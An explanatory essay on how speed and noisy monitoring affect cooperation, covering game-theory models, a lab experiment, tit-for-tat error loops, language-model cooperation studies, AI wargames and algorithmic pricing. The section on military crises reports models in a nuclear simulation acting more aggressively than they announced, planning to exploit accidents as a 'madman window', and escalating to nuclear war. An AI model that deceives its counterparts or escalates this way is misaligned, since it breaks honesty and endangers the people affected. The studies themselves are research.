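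In their model, the average price over a period is normally distributed around a level that depends on total output, and its variance is inversely proportional to the length of the period. To see what this does, return to the partners with π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.0003 per day. Suppose that cheating lowers the average of a day's news by one standard deviation. Over an hour, the noise in the average is nearly five times as large, so cheating shifts it by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The partners choose the best cutoff for each period length and end cooperation whenever the news falls below it. The value of cooperation, calculated with the formula above, is then:

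| Period length | Value of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | 0.67 |
| 30 minutes | 0.45 |
| 10 minutes | 0 |

With the tripled complaints, cooperation was still worth 0.75 no matter how short the periods became. Here, cooperation disappears as the periods shorten from thirty minutes to ten, even though the only change is how often the partners can act.

Cooperation fails when periods are very short because the chance of a false alarm shrinks more slowly than the temptation to cheat. If a period is a hundredth as long, cheating for one period earns about a hundredth as much, so the extra risk of punishment needed to deter it can also be a hundredth as large. But with normally distributed news, the chance of a false alarm falls only to roughly a tenth. Since there are a hundred times as many periods, the partners suffer about ten times as many false alarms per day. Sannikov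 and Skrzypacz show that as periods get shorter, the harm from false alarms eventually exceeds any gain from cooperating.

Very long periods also hurt collusion, because a firm can cheat for a long time before its rival responds. Collusive profits are therefore highest at some intermediate period length.

Collusion can fail even when anyone could tell whether the firms were colluding. In one version of the model, today's price depends partly on yesterday's, and the price is higher under collusion than under competition. But a firm deciding whether to produce a little more right now cares only about how much this will change the next piece of information, which is nearly all noise.

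The firms might try to avoid price wars by shifting profits between them. For instance, they could take turns, with one firm producing the monopoly quantity while the other stays idle. If the price falls too low, the idle firm has probably been producing in secret, so the active firm gets to keep its turn for longer. But then the active firm wants to produce too much itself, to push the price down and extend its turn. Because the price depends only on total output, the firms can't tell from it which of them was responsible. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that no scheme of this sort works in the limit, even if the firms can sign binding contracts to pay each other amounts that depend on the price. The same is true of a business partnership in which each partner sees the joint profit but not the other's effort.

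Their real-world example is the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid. The cartel first set a target price and watched the market, but this failed. At a dinner in Chicago, European executives blamed the American company ADM for low prices, and an ADM executive replied that one could point a lot of fingers, though ADM was producing too much. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Members could then see who had cheated, using a month of evidence at a time. This was slower than watching the market price, but the cartel needed it to raise the price for its customers.

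### Sudden news and changing noise

A later paper, *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010), considers two-player games in which continuous and sudden news arrive together. Firms that sell chemicals, for example, might follow a futures price that moves almost continuously, and occasionally learn that a large customer has switched supplier. The players can use sudden news to start a punishment that hurts both of them, such as a price war, or to shift future payoffs from one to the other. When they act very frequently, continuous news is useful only for shifting payoffs, because it would too often trigger punishments that hurt both players when neither had cheated.

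Whether the evidence shows which agent cheated therefore matters a great deal for fast agents. If each agent's behaviour produces separate evidence, some business can shift from a suspected cheater to its partner, at little loss to the pair. When the agents see only a joint result, they can respond to continuous bad news only by punishing each other, and at high speed the losses from doing so outweigh the benefits.

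Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, study one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones, like a seller whose buyers keep changing. Cooperation again collapses when news arrives continuously, but only if cheating changes the signal's average and not its variance. If cheating makes the signal even slightly more variable, a patient player can get almost the full value of cooperation as the periods shrink.

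This is because a small increase in variability makes extreme readings far more likely. Suppose cheating raises the standard deviation by 10%. A reading at least four standard deviations above the average, measured by the standard deviation under honest play, becomes about 4 times as likely, and a reading at least six above becomes about 25 times as likely. These ratios don't depend on the length of the period. As the periods get shorter, the temptation to cheat in each one shrinks, so the players can deter cheating by reacting only to increasingly extreme readings, and false alarms nearly vanish.

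If cheating makes the signal less variable, only some cooperation survives. Fudenberg and Levine call the case where cheating leaves the variance unchanged a "knife-edge". Real cheating will seldom leave it exactly unchanged, so cooperation won't necessarily collapse. But to take advantage of this, agents must know quite precisely how often extreme readings occur by chance, and agents that have dealt with each other only briefly may not.

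### Patience measured against evidence

These models differ in what kind of news players get, which makes it hard to say in general how much evidence cooperation requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that covers almost any noisy signal:

gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

The gain here is for one round, averaged over the game. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the average of the squared proportional changes, weighted by each signal's probability under honest play. In the example with good and bad days, cheating doubles the chance of a bad day, from 10% to 20%, and cuts the chance of a good day by a ninth, so detectability is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 0.11.

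The bound holds in every equilibrium, whether players see the same signals or different ones. It holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each player what to do. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, players can do little better than they would by treating each round as the only one.

When rounds last a millisecond, each one contains almost no evidence, but 1 − δ is also tiny. For short periods 1 − δ is about r × Δ, and in the usual models detectability is also proportional to Δ, so their ratio stays about the same however fast the players act. As Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, frequent play falls exactly on the borderline between their conditions for failure and success, so whether cooperation survives depends on the details of the news.

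Cooperation survives in one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples. Two players each earn 1 from mutual cooperation, and a lone cheater earns 2 while the victim loses 1. Both players see a separate noisy signal of each player's action, so they can tell who probably cheated. Suppose that over about a day this signal matches the player's action 60% of the time, and that shorter periods provide proportionally less evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas then imply that, for very short periods, the players can't average 0.9 each if the interest rate is above about 8% a day, but they can if it is below about 0.05% a day. The rate of 0.0003 used above is 0.03%, so these players could cooperate at any speed.

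The gap between 8% and 0.05% is wide, and between those rates the formulas don't settle whether the players can reach 0.9.

Knowing whom to blame becomes more important as groups grow. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), each member's result depends partly on luck, independently of everyone else's, so the information the group needs in each round is proportional to the number of members. A market price contains only a limited amount of information, however many sellers there are. If sellers see only the price, doubling their number requires δ to be about twice as close to 1. Ratings on an online marketplace avoid this limit because each new seller has its own ratings.

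A group can check its members occasionally instead of watching everyone all the time. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits, which reveal each member's result with a small probability, make nearly the best possible use of limited information. Punishing the whole group for missing a target works far worse, because a single member rarely determines whether the group misses it. A collective penalty therefore has to be enormous to deter that member, and the patience this requires grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

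They cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers, as a real example of targeted punishment. The federation monitors its members' sales and can impound an offender's syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize the farm. Members do not seem to comply out of fear of a general price war.

Faster play in a market of many agents brings δ closer to 1, but that alone wouldn't remove these limits. If evidence accumulates at the same rate as before, each shorter round also provides less of it.

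### An experiment with noisy prices

The theory assumes that players weigh evidence and temptation correctly. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested it with people in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*. At Tilburg University, 288 participants played in pairs as rival firms, each producing either 3 or 4 units per period. On average, each firm earned 2 points if both produced 3, the cooperative choice, and nothing if both produced 4. If only one firm produced 4, it earned 4 points and its rival lost 1.

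Participants saw the market price but not the other firm's output. One extra unit lowered the price by 1, but random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 could easily hide this. Depending on the version, firms could change their output every period, every two periods or every three. The researchers chose the numbers so that, in theory, only the two-period version could sustain cooperation. Firms that could change output every period had too little evidence for each decision, while a three-period wait made cheating too profitable.

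Even in the middle version, false alarms should be expensive. Two players who always cooperated could expect to earn 29.4 euros each, while the best equilibrium would pay 23.8 euros. A player who never cooperated could expect 10 euros.

Each participant played seven games against different partners. In half of the sessions, partners could chat freely for two minutes before each game.

| | Every period | Every two periods | Every three periods |
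|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without chat | 27.7% | 24.1% | 22.9% |
| Cooperation with chat | 70.1% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Length of initial cooperation with chat (periods) | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Chats that included a threat | 39.9% | 20.8% | 19.0% |
| Chats that discussed leniency | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

Without chat, the period length made no significant difference to cooperation. This doesn't refute the theory, under which cooperation in the middle version is possible but not guaranteed. Pairs may have failed to coordinate on it. Chat was meant to solve that problem, and it roughly tripled cooperation in all three versions.

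With chat, the predicted inverted U appeared, but not in every measure. Average cooperation was only slightly higher in the middle version, and the differences weren't significant. But partners in the middle version kept cooperating about twice as long before the first defection as partners in the other versions.

The games ended at random, and those in the middle version happened to last longer, about 17 periods on average compared with 10 and 12 in the other two. Longer games leave more time for an unbroken run of cooperation, so part of the difference could be luck. After adjusting for game length, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo found that average cooperation was 11 percentage points lower with changes every period than in the middle version, and 13 points lower with changes every three. But the adjusted difference in initial cooperation between changes every period and every two was no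 longer significant. The inverted U is probably real, but it is small compared with the effect of two minutes' conversation.

The chats suggest why people cooperated so much even where the theory ruled it out. With changes every period, they talked more about not reacting too soon to a low price. One participant wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Partners who discussed leniency in the two faster versions also tended to cooperate for longer. People often kept these promises, even though in theory they are worthless because each partner could exploit the other's leniency. Two programs that each maximise their own payoff might not keep them.

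### What software agents can see of each other

Whether speed helps two software agents therefore depends partly on what they can observe. Some of their dealings, such as completed payments, leave an exact record. If both agents can read a log of posted prices, neither has to guess whether the other has cut its price. A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and that nobody has altered it, so the sender can't later deny having made an offer. When cheating would show up in such records, the condition for perfect monitoring applies, and a quicker response makes cheating less attractive.

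A seller can still give secret discounts that don't appear in the log of posted prices. A signature proves only that an agent sent a message, not that the message is true. For example, an agent that checked four of forty suppliers can sign a message saying it checked them all.

Effort is hard to observe because careless work often produces the same answer as careful work. The agent that checked only four suppliers may still have found the cheapest one. Quality tends to become clear later, and how useful the evidence is to fast partners depends on its form. A crash in software that another agent wrote is sudden bad news, which even very fast partners can use if crashes are much more common after careless work. Praise from customers is good news, but a minute without it is almost no evidence of careless work. A revenue figure that several agents affect is more like the market price in Sannikov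 and Skrzypacz's model. It changes constantly, each change is mostly noise, and it doesn't show who was responsible. Separate records of each agent's work would help more than checking the shared figure more often.

Intent is the hardest to observe. An agent may miss a delivery because a server broke or because it chose to serve a better-paying customer first. A seller may cut its price to take customers from rivals or because its costs have fallen. The log can record the time of the price cut to the microsecond but not the reason for it.

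## Mistakes, retaliation loops and the loss of time to think

An agent that can't tell why its partner defected will punish an accident as if it were cheating. Noisy signals cause these false alarms, but accidents also happen when both players see every move exactly, such as when a server times out or a program sends the wrong order. The harm depends on the players' strategies, and tit-for-tat handles these mistakes badly despite its success in Axelrod's tournaments.

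### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have always cooperated. Then A defects by mistake. In the next round B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles every round after that. With Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end this alternating retaliation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect from then on. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. The two mistakes are equally likely.

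Let every move go wrong with a small probability ε, independently of the others. In the long run the pair then spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, however small ε is. To see why, trace A's move in round n backwards. It is a copy of B's move in round n − 1, which is a copy of A's move in round n − 2, and so on back to the start, where both players meant to cooperate. A mistake at any step reverses the move, so A cooperates in round n if the number of mistakes along the chain is even. The chance of an even number minus the chance of an odd number is 1 − 2ε after one step, and each further step multiplies it by 1 − 2ε again. The probability that A cooperates in round n is therefore

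½ × [1 + (1 − 2ε)^n],

which approaches ½ as n grows. B's move in the same round goes back along a different chain, which shares no moves with A's and so no mistakes. The two moves are independent, each is cooperative half the time, and each combination has a probability of ¼.

The average payoff is then 2.25 points, which *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes is the same as two players would earn by tossing a coin for every move. The error rate affects only how long the decline takes. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), rare errors end such loops after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, and the long-run shares don't depend on the first moves.

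### From rounds to seconds

If players make one error in every 10,000 moves and each round has two moves, the first mistake comes after about 5,000 rounds on average. That takes almost 14 years at one round a day and 50 seconds at 100 rounds a second.

Getting back to cooperation takes three times as long, about 15,000 rounds, because half of the second mistakes lead to mutual defection instead. That is 41 years at one round a day, or two and a half minutes at 100 rounds a second.

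At one round a day, people can easily step in. Someone notices the odd result and phones the other side, so the retaliation loop lasts only a day or two. At 100 rounds a second, a manager might need ten minutes to notice the problem and reset both programs. By then, random errors will usually have restored cooperation and broken it again.

Speed also worsens faults that last for a period of clock time, because they affect more moves. A one-second outage affects at most one move if the agents act once an hour, but at 100 rounds a second it can force an agent to defect 100 times in a row. Two tit-for-tat players then keep defecting after the outage ends, since each has just seen the other defect.

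### Strategies that forgive

There is a good reply to all this, which is to use a better strategy. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and, after a defection, still cooperates with some probability q. If q is too high, a partner can take advantage of it. With Axelrod's payoffs, a single defection gains 2 points, because the cheater gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the cheater 3 points. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

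3δ(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

When q = 0, this is the condition for ordinary tit-for-tat, δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.9, players can forgive about a quarter of defections, and that share rises toward a third as δ approaches 1. Faster play raises δ, so it makes forgiveness slightly safer.

Errors lower the chance of forgiveness that stable cooperation allows. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* studies players who move in turn, where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. With an error rate of ε, the chance of forgiving a partner that defected on a cooperator can be at most 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). One error in 10,000 moves hardly changes this limit, but if b is twice c, stable cooperation of this kind requires an error rate below 25%.

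After a single mistake, one of the two players must respond to a defection in each round, and forgives it with probability q. Cooperation returns after 1/q rounds on average, or three rounds if q is a third. With that value of q and one error in 10,000 moves, both players cooperate in more than 99.9% of rounds.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake.

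| Both players use | Rounds until both cooperate again (average) | At one round a day | At 100 rounds a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | never | never | never |
| Tit-for-tat | 15,000 | 41 years | 2.5 minutes |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 3 | 3 days | 0.03 seconds |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 days | 0.02 seconds |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well among players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted. But it only works if the player who made the mistake knows about it. If A cooperated but B's records wrongly show a defection, A has no reason to accept B's retaliation, and the loop starts anyway.

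When agents use a forgiving strategy, faster play speeds up mistakes and repairs equally, so the share of rounds lost stays the same. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* found that to succeed under noise, a cooperative strategy must recover quickly from mistakes without letting defectors exploit it too much. Machine speed leaves people no time to repair mistakes, but this matters only for those the strategy can't repair by itself.

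Generous strategies recover well from isolated mistakes. Even after a one-second outage, two generous players would be cooperating again within about four rounds. But if a faulty update makes an agent defect all the time, forgiveness won't help, and somebody has to fix the update. At 100 rounds a second, a ten-minute fix takes 60,000 rounds. An agent that deals with many partners at once may also let its reaction to one affect how it treats another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that such spillovers call for more forgiveness than a single relationship does.

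### Does thinking longer help?

Fast play also leaves an agent less time to think before it responds. The evidence is mixed on whether this harms cooperation.

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. People also gave more when they had to answer within ten seconds than when they had to wait. The researchers concluded that cooperation may be intuitive, and that reflection makes people more selfish. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment in 2017. When they counted everyone, the time limit changed contributions by less than half a percentage point. A gap of about ten points appeared only when they left out the people who had missed the limit, about two-thirds of the group under pressure. Those who remained may already have been more cooperative. Hurrying people probably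 doesn't change how much they contribute in these games.

Language models at first seemed to fit the 2012 result much better than people do. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game with three others. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a fund that doubled them and split the total four ways. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and in 33% when it first had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning.

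Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with their "reasoning" counterparts, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials:

| Model without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
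| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The direction is the same in every pair, but the size varies enormously. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the first place.

These were single rounds, in which defecting earns a player the most, and the instructions described any future interaction as uncertain. Li and Shirado also ran ten-round games without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 cooperated more over time and GPT-4o cooperated less. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

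*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each per round. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. In every round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini was the least cooperative, giving 5 tokens or fewer about 69% of the time.

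But the agents received new labels in every round, so nobody could hold a particular member to account later. The reasoning model o3-mini also contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the figure for the high setting comes from a single run.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In single rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it reasoned first. This confirms the earlier finding that reasoning models defect, but newer ordinary models now defect about as often.

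When the same two or three players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users keep moving to the models that earn more, and there repetition brought the score to 0.99. Changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, grim trigger needs only a 50% chance of another round to sustain cooperation, so every version met the condition. Shortening the rounds further would probably not have helped these models either.

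*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also suggests that reasoning needn't lead to defection. Models were told how similar their partner was to them. Most always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. Two players who are sure to choose alike do better by both cooperating, and the models followed this logic more closely when they reasoned more.

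Most plausibly, reasoning makes a model respond more to the incentives it has noticed. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often worked out the payoffs of a single round and defected for that reason, even in repeated games. If a model overlooks the later rounds, their payoffs can't influence its choice, however fast or slow the play.

*SODE* also found that reasoning models cut their cooperation sharply after a betrayal. Of two ordinary models, one cut it only mildly and the other, Llama, tended to cooperate more. A long memory may also prolong the response to an old betrayal. *The Memory Curse* (2026) let seven models see between 0 and 80 past rounds of four games and found that longer recall reduced cooperation, even with a known 99% chance of playing again. Agents like these could respond to a single accidental defection with many rounds of retaliation.

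Language models are too slow to choose each move at 100 rounds a second. In Li and Shirado's tests, GPT-4o took about 2 seconds to answer and o1 took 26, so 2,600 rounds would pass while o1 produced one answer. At that pace, a language model has to choose its strategy beforehand and leave a simpler program to carry it out. This may not be a disadvantage, because the model can take an hour to consider what mistakes might happen and settle on generous tit-for-tat. The program won't abandon that strategy in the middle of a dispute, and it will fail only in situations that nobody considered.

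### Explaining a mistake

When an accident leads to conflict, partners can also talk about it. Chat helped a great deal in the experiment with noisy prices. Software can't have such a conversation between two moves a hundredth of a second apart, but it can attach a short standard message to its next move, marking the last one as an error.

An agent that defects on purpose can also apologize and call it an accident. In the model in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, apologies raise cooperation after errors if they are sincere, and the simplest way to prove sincerity is to compensate the victim. With Axelrod's payoffs, a transfer of 3 points gives the victim as much as cooperation would have and leaves the defector with 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. This removes the incentive to defect on purpose and then apologize.

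Partners can agree on such payments before play starts. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the models proposed contracts that attached payments to particular actions, voted on them, and then played a single round. Payoffs rose to 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for repetition. Because the models negotiated beforehand, the speed of the round itself would have made no difference. But a contract can cover only what the parties anticipated, and somebody has to enforce the payments.

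A human principal, the person or firm an agent works for, can add facts from outside the game. A buyer's program records only that a delivery failed. The buyer may know that the supplier's warehouse flooded that morning and that the two firms have worked together for twenty years. That knowledge comes too late if the program has already cancelled the contract and signed another.

### Military crises

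Military crises are harder because a forgiving strategy can't undo the damage from a mistaken missile strike or from the reply to it, even if cooperation resumes. By contrast, two trading partners who quarrel for three rounds lose only three rounds of profit.

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. Greater autonomy makes sense as a threat, since an enemy can't hope to talk a machine out of retaliating, but it removes the person who could recognise an accident. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to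 de-escalate. The study was exploratory, and one wargame can show how such an escalation might unfold but not how likely it is.

Others have described the same danger in war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warned that competition might push the pace of combat beyond what people can follow, so that they lose control over escalation and find it harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of "flash wars", named after flash crashes in financial markets.

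*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two more recent simulations, both from 2024, that put language models in command. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

Payne's own simulation had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, a model had to assess the situation and predict its rival's next move. It then announced an intention, which it was free to ignore. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was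 an accident.

Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The models sometimes planned to profit from them, whereas a contrite player would have tried to make up for them. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", because the rival might now think GPT-5.2 was unpredictable. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times an accident had made an already extreme choice worse.

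The models weren't forgiving either. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from minor to total. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Announcements did little to calm the conflict, because the models often didn't act as they had announced. In the middle range of the list, 70% of Claude's actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

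Lack of time to think can't explain this, because the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, winning six of eight after losing all four without one. The deadline was a known final turn and didn't reduce the time the models had to consider each move, so the change looks more like the unravelling that a known last round causes in theory. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

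The design may also have encouraged aggression. Each game ended with a winner, and the instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable. Still, the results suggest that a slower pace would not be enough to keep such agents from escalating. Extra time helps if someone uses it to consider whether the last move was an accident, but these models mostly used it to plan their next move.

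A human commander might ask, but only if the system waits for an answer before acting. An agreed pause, like the circuit breakers that halt trading on an exchange, would give both sides time to ask and answer. Without an agreement, each side may fear that the other will strike while it waits.

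## Automated pricing: quick reactions, high prices and price wars

A shop can reverse a price cut within minutes, so it can leave its responses to software more safely than an army can. Every rival can also see posted prices, so a price cut is easy to detect.

Suppose two shops sell the same product for $15. It costs each of them $10, and 200 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper. At equal prices, each shop sells 100 and earns $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $14, it gets all 200 customers and earns $800 a day, $300 more than before, until the other matches the cut. Both then earn $400 a day, $100 less than before the cut. If the rival takes a week to match, the first shop gains $2,100 and takes three weeks to lose it again. If the rival takes a minute, the first shop gains 21 cents and loses it in three minutes.

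Baker (1996), who ran the economics bureau of the US Federal Trade Commission, made this argument in a speech about electronic markets. He added that quick matching can also discourage new sellers, who usually have to undercut existing ones to win customers. Fast price information helps buyers compare shops but also lets each shop see when to respond.

### The airlines' fare system

Baker had worked on the US government's first case about price-fixing by computer. In the late 1980s, nearly every American airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which passed them on to other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Airlines filed changes at least once every working day. In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the US Department of Justice alleged that eight airlines had used the system to fix fares.

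An airline that wanted a higher fare filed it with a "first ticket date" in the future. Nobody could buy at that fare yet, so the airline lost no customers while it waited to see what its rivals did. If they filed the same increase for the same date, all the fares went up together. If they didn't, the airline could postpone the date or withdraw the fare. In the experiments with sliders, cooperation stayed low because too few players would raise their level first, but an airline using first ticket dates could go first and lose almost nothing.

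Airlines could also explain their price cuts. In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discount to all its flights on that route. American then filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and an expiry date a few days away. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its Chicago discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

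The footnote codes showed why an airline had cut a fare, which an ordinary price log does not, so the airline could punish a rival without accidentally starting a wider fare war.

The government identified more than fifty such agreements. An economist working for the government estimated that just one of them had cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without going to trial or admitting anything. The settlement banned first ticket dates and limited how often ATPCO could send the airlines each other's fare changes. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell in response to the investigation.

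Daily updates were fast enough for the airlines to coordinate this way. Quick detection made cheating unprofitable, but the airlines also needed a way to agree on which fares to raise, which the dates and codes provided. Airlines now use far more sophisticated pricing software. Modi (2026) argues that this software may help them collude by letting them exchange nonpublic fare data, and that traditional antitrust law can't fully address the harm.

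### How one fast seller can raise every price

The airlines allegedly colluded, but *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that speed can raise prices without collusion if some sellers are faster than others.

In their simplest example, two sellers offer similar products. With prices converted to dollars, each seller's number of customers per week is

100 − 10 × own price + 10 × rival's price,

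and to keep things simple the products cost nothing to supply. If both sellers set their prices at the same moment and keep them all week, each does best by charging $5 plus half of the other's price. The only pair of prices that fits both rules is $10 and $10.

Now let the second seller change its price at any time while the first must choose a price for the whole week. Whatever the slow seller charges, the fast one responds with $5 plus half of that. The slow seller knows this. If it cuts its price by $1, it would gain 10 customers from a rival that stood still, but it gains only 5 from a rival that automatically comes down by 50 cents. Price cuts are now half as effective, so the slow seller charges more. Putting the fast seller's rule into the formula gives the slow seller a weekly profit of

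p × (150 − 5p),

which is highest at p = $15. The fast seller then charges $12.50.

| | Slow seller: price, customers, profit | Fast seller: price, customers, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both set prices once a week | $10, 100, $1,000 | $10, 100, $1,000 |
| Fast seller responds halfway through the week | $12, 90, $1,080 | $11, 110, $1,210 |
| Fast seller responds at once | $15, 75, $1,125 | $12.50, 125, $1,562.50 |

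Both sellers earn more, and the average customer pays $13.44 instead of $10, though neither seller has threatened the other. The fast seller undercuts the slow one because that is most profitable, and it would do the same if the market were about to close for good. Unlike cooperation under grim trigger, the higher prices therefore don't depend on the sellers expecting to compete again.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* describes a hypothetical fast shop that always charges $3 less than its slower rival. This rule raises prices at both shops, even though it looks like fierce competition. The slow shop can't win customers by cutting its price, since the gap will stay at $3, so it raises its price instead. A competitive price of $15 becomes $20 at the slow shop and $17 at the fast one.

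In this model, prices stay above $10 because one seller reacts faster than the other. If the slow seller bought equally fast software and both simply chose their best price each time, prices would fall back to $10, so a seller can gain by staying slow.

Two equally fast sellers can still end up with high prices if each commits to a rule for a while, as a firm does when it updates its program less often than the program updates its prices. Suppose both use the rule "$10 plus a third of the rival's price". Both then charge $15 and earn $1,500, the most they could earn together. Neither can do better with a different rule, because if one cut its price, the other's price would drop by a third as much, which is just enough to make the cut unprofitable. An investigator would find no punishment in these rules, only small adjustments like those competing firms make all the time.

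These high competitive prices could make collusion harder. In the table, the fast seller earns $1,562.50 without any agreement, more than the $1,500 it would earn if both sellers charged $15. Brown and MacKay make the related point that when firms earn more from competing, a return to competition is a weaker punishment for cheating.

### Hourly prices at five retailers

To see how speeds differ in practice, Brown and MacKay recorded prices every hour from April 2018 to October 2019 at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They followed seven brands of allergy medicine and collected about 3.6 million prices. They refer to the retailers by letter:

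| Retailer | When prices change | Price of identical products, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | within the hour | – |
| B | within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | once a week, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

Slower retailers charge higher prices, as the model predicts. The fast retailers also seem to respond to the slow ones. When D changed the price of a product, A made 13% more changes than usual to its own price over the next three days, and B made 34% more.

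The price gaps could have other causes. For example, customers of D and E may care less about price. Brown and MacKay tested for differences in shipping costs and found that these explained little. In the 2021 version of the paper, they also fitted a larger model to the five retailers, allowing for differences in demand. They estimated that unequal speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, with retailer A gaining the most, at 22% more profit. If the same effect held for all the personal care products that these retailers sell online, shoppers would lose about $300 million a year.

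That estimate is rough because Brown and MacKay had no sales figures and estimated market shares from Google searches. They also assumed that fast retailers respond before the slow ones have sold much, although in their data the response took two or three days to show up. In the two-seller example, a lag of three days out of seven would lower the prices from $15 and $12.50 to about $12.35 and $11.18. Faster responses than those of 2019 could therefore raise prices further, as long as some retailers remain slow.

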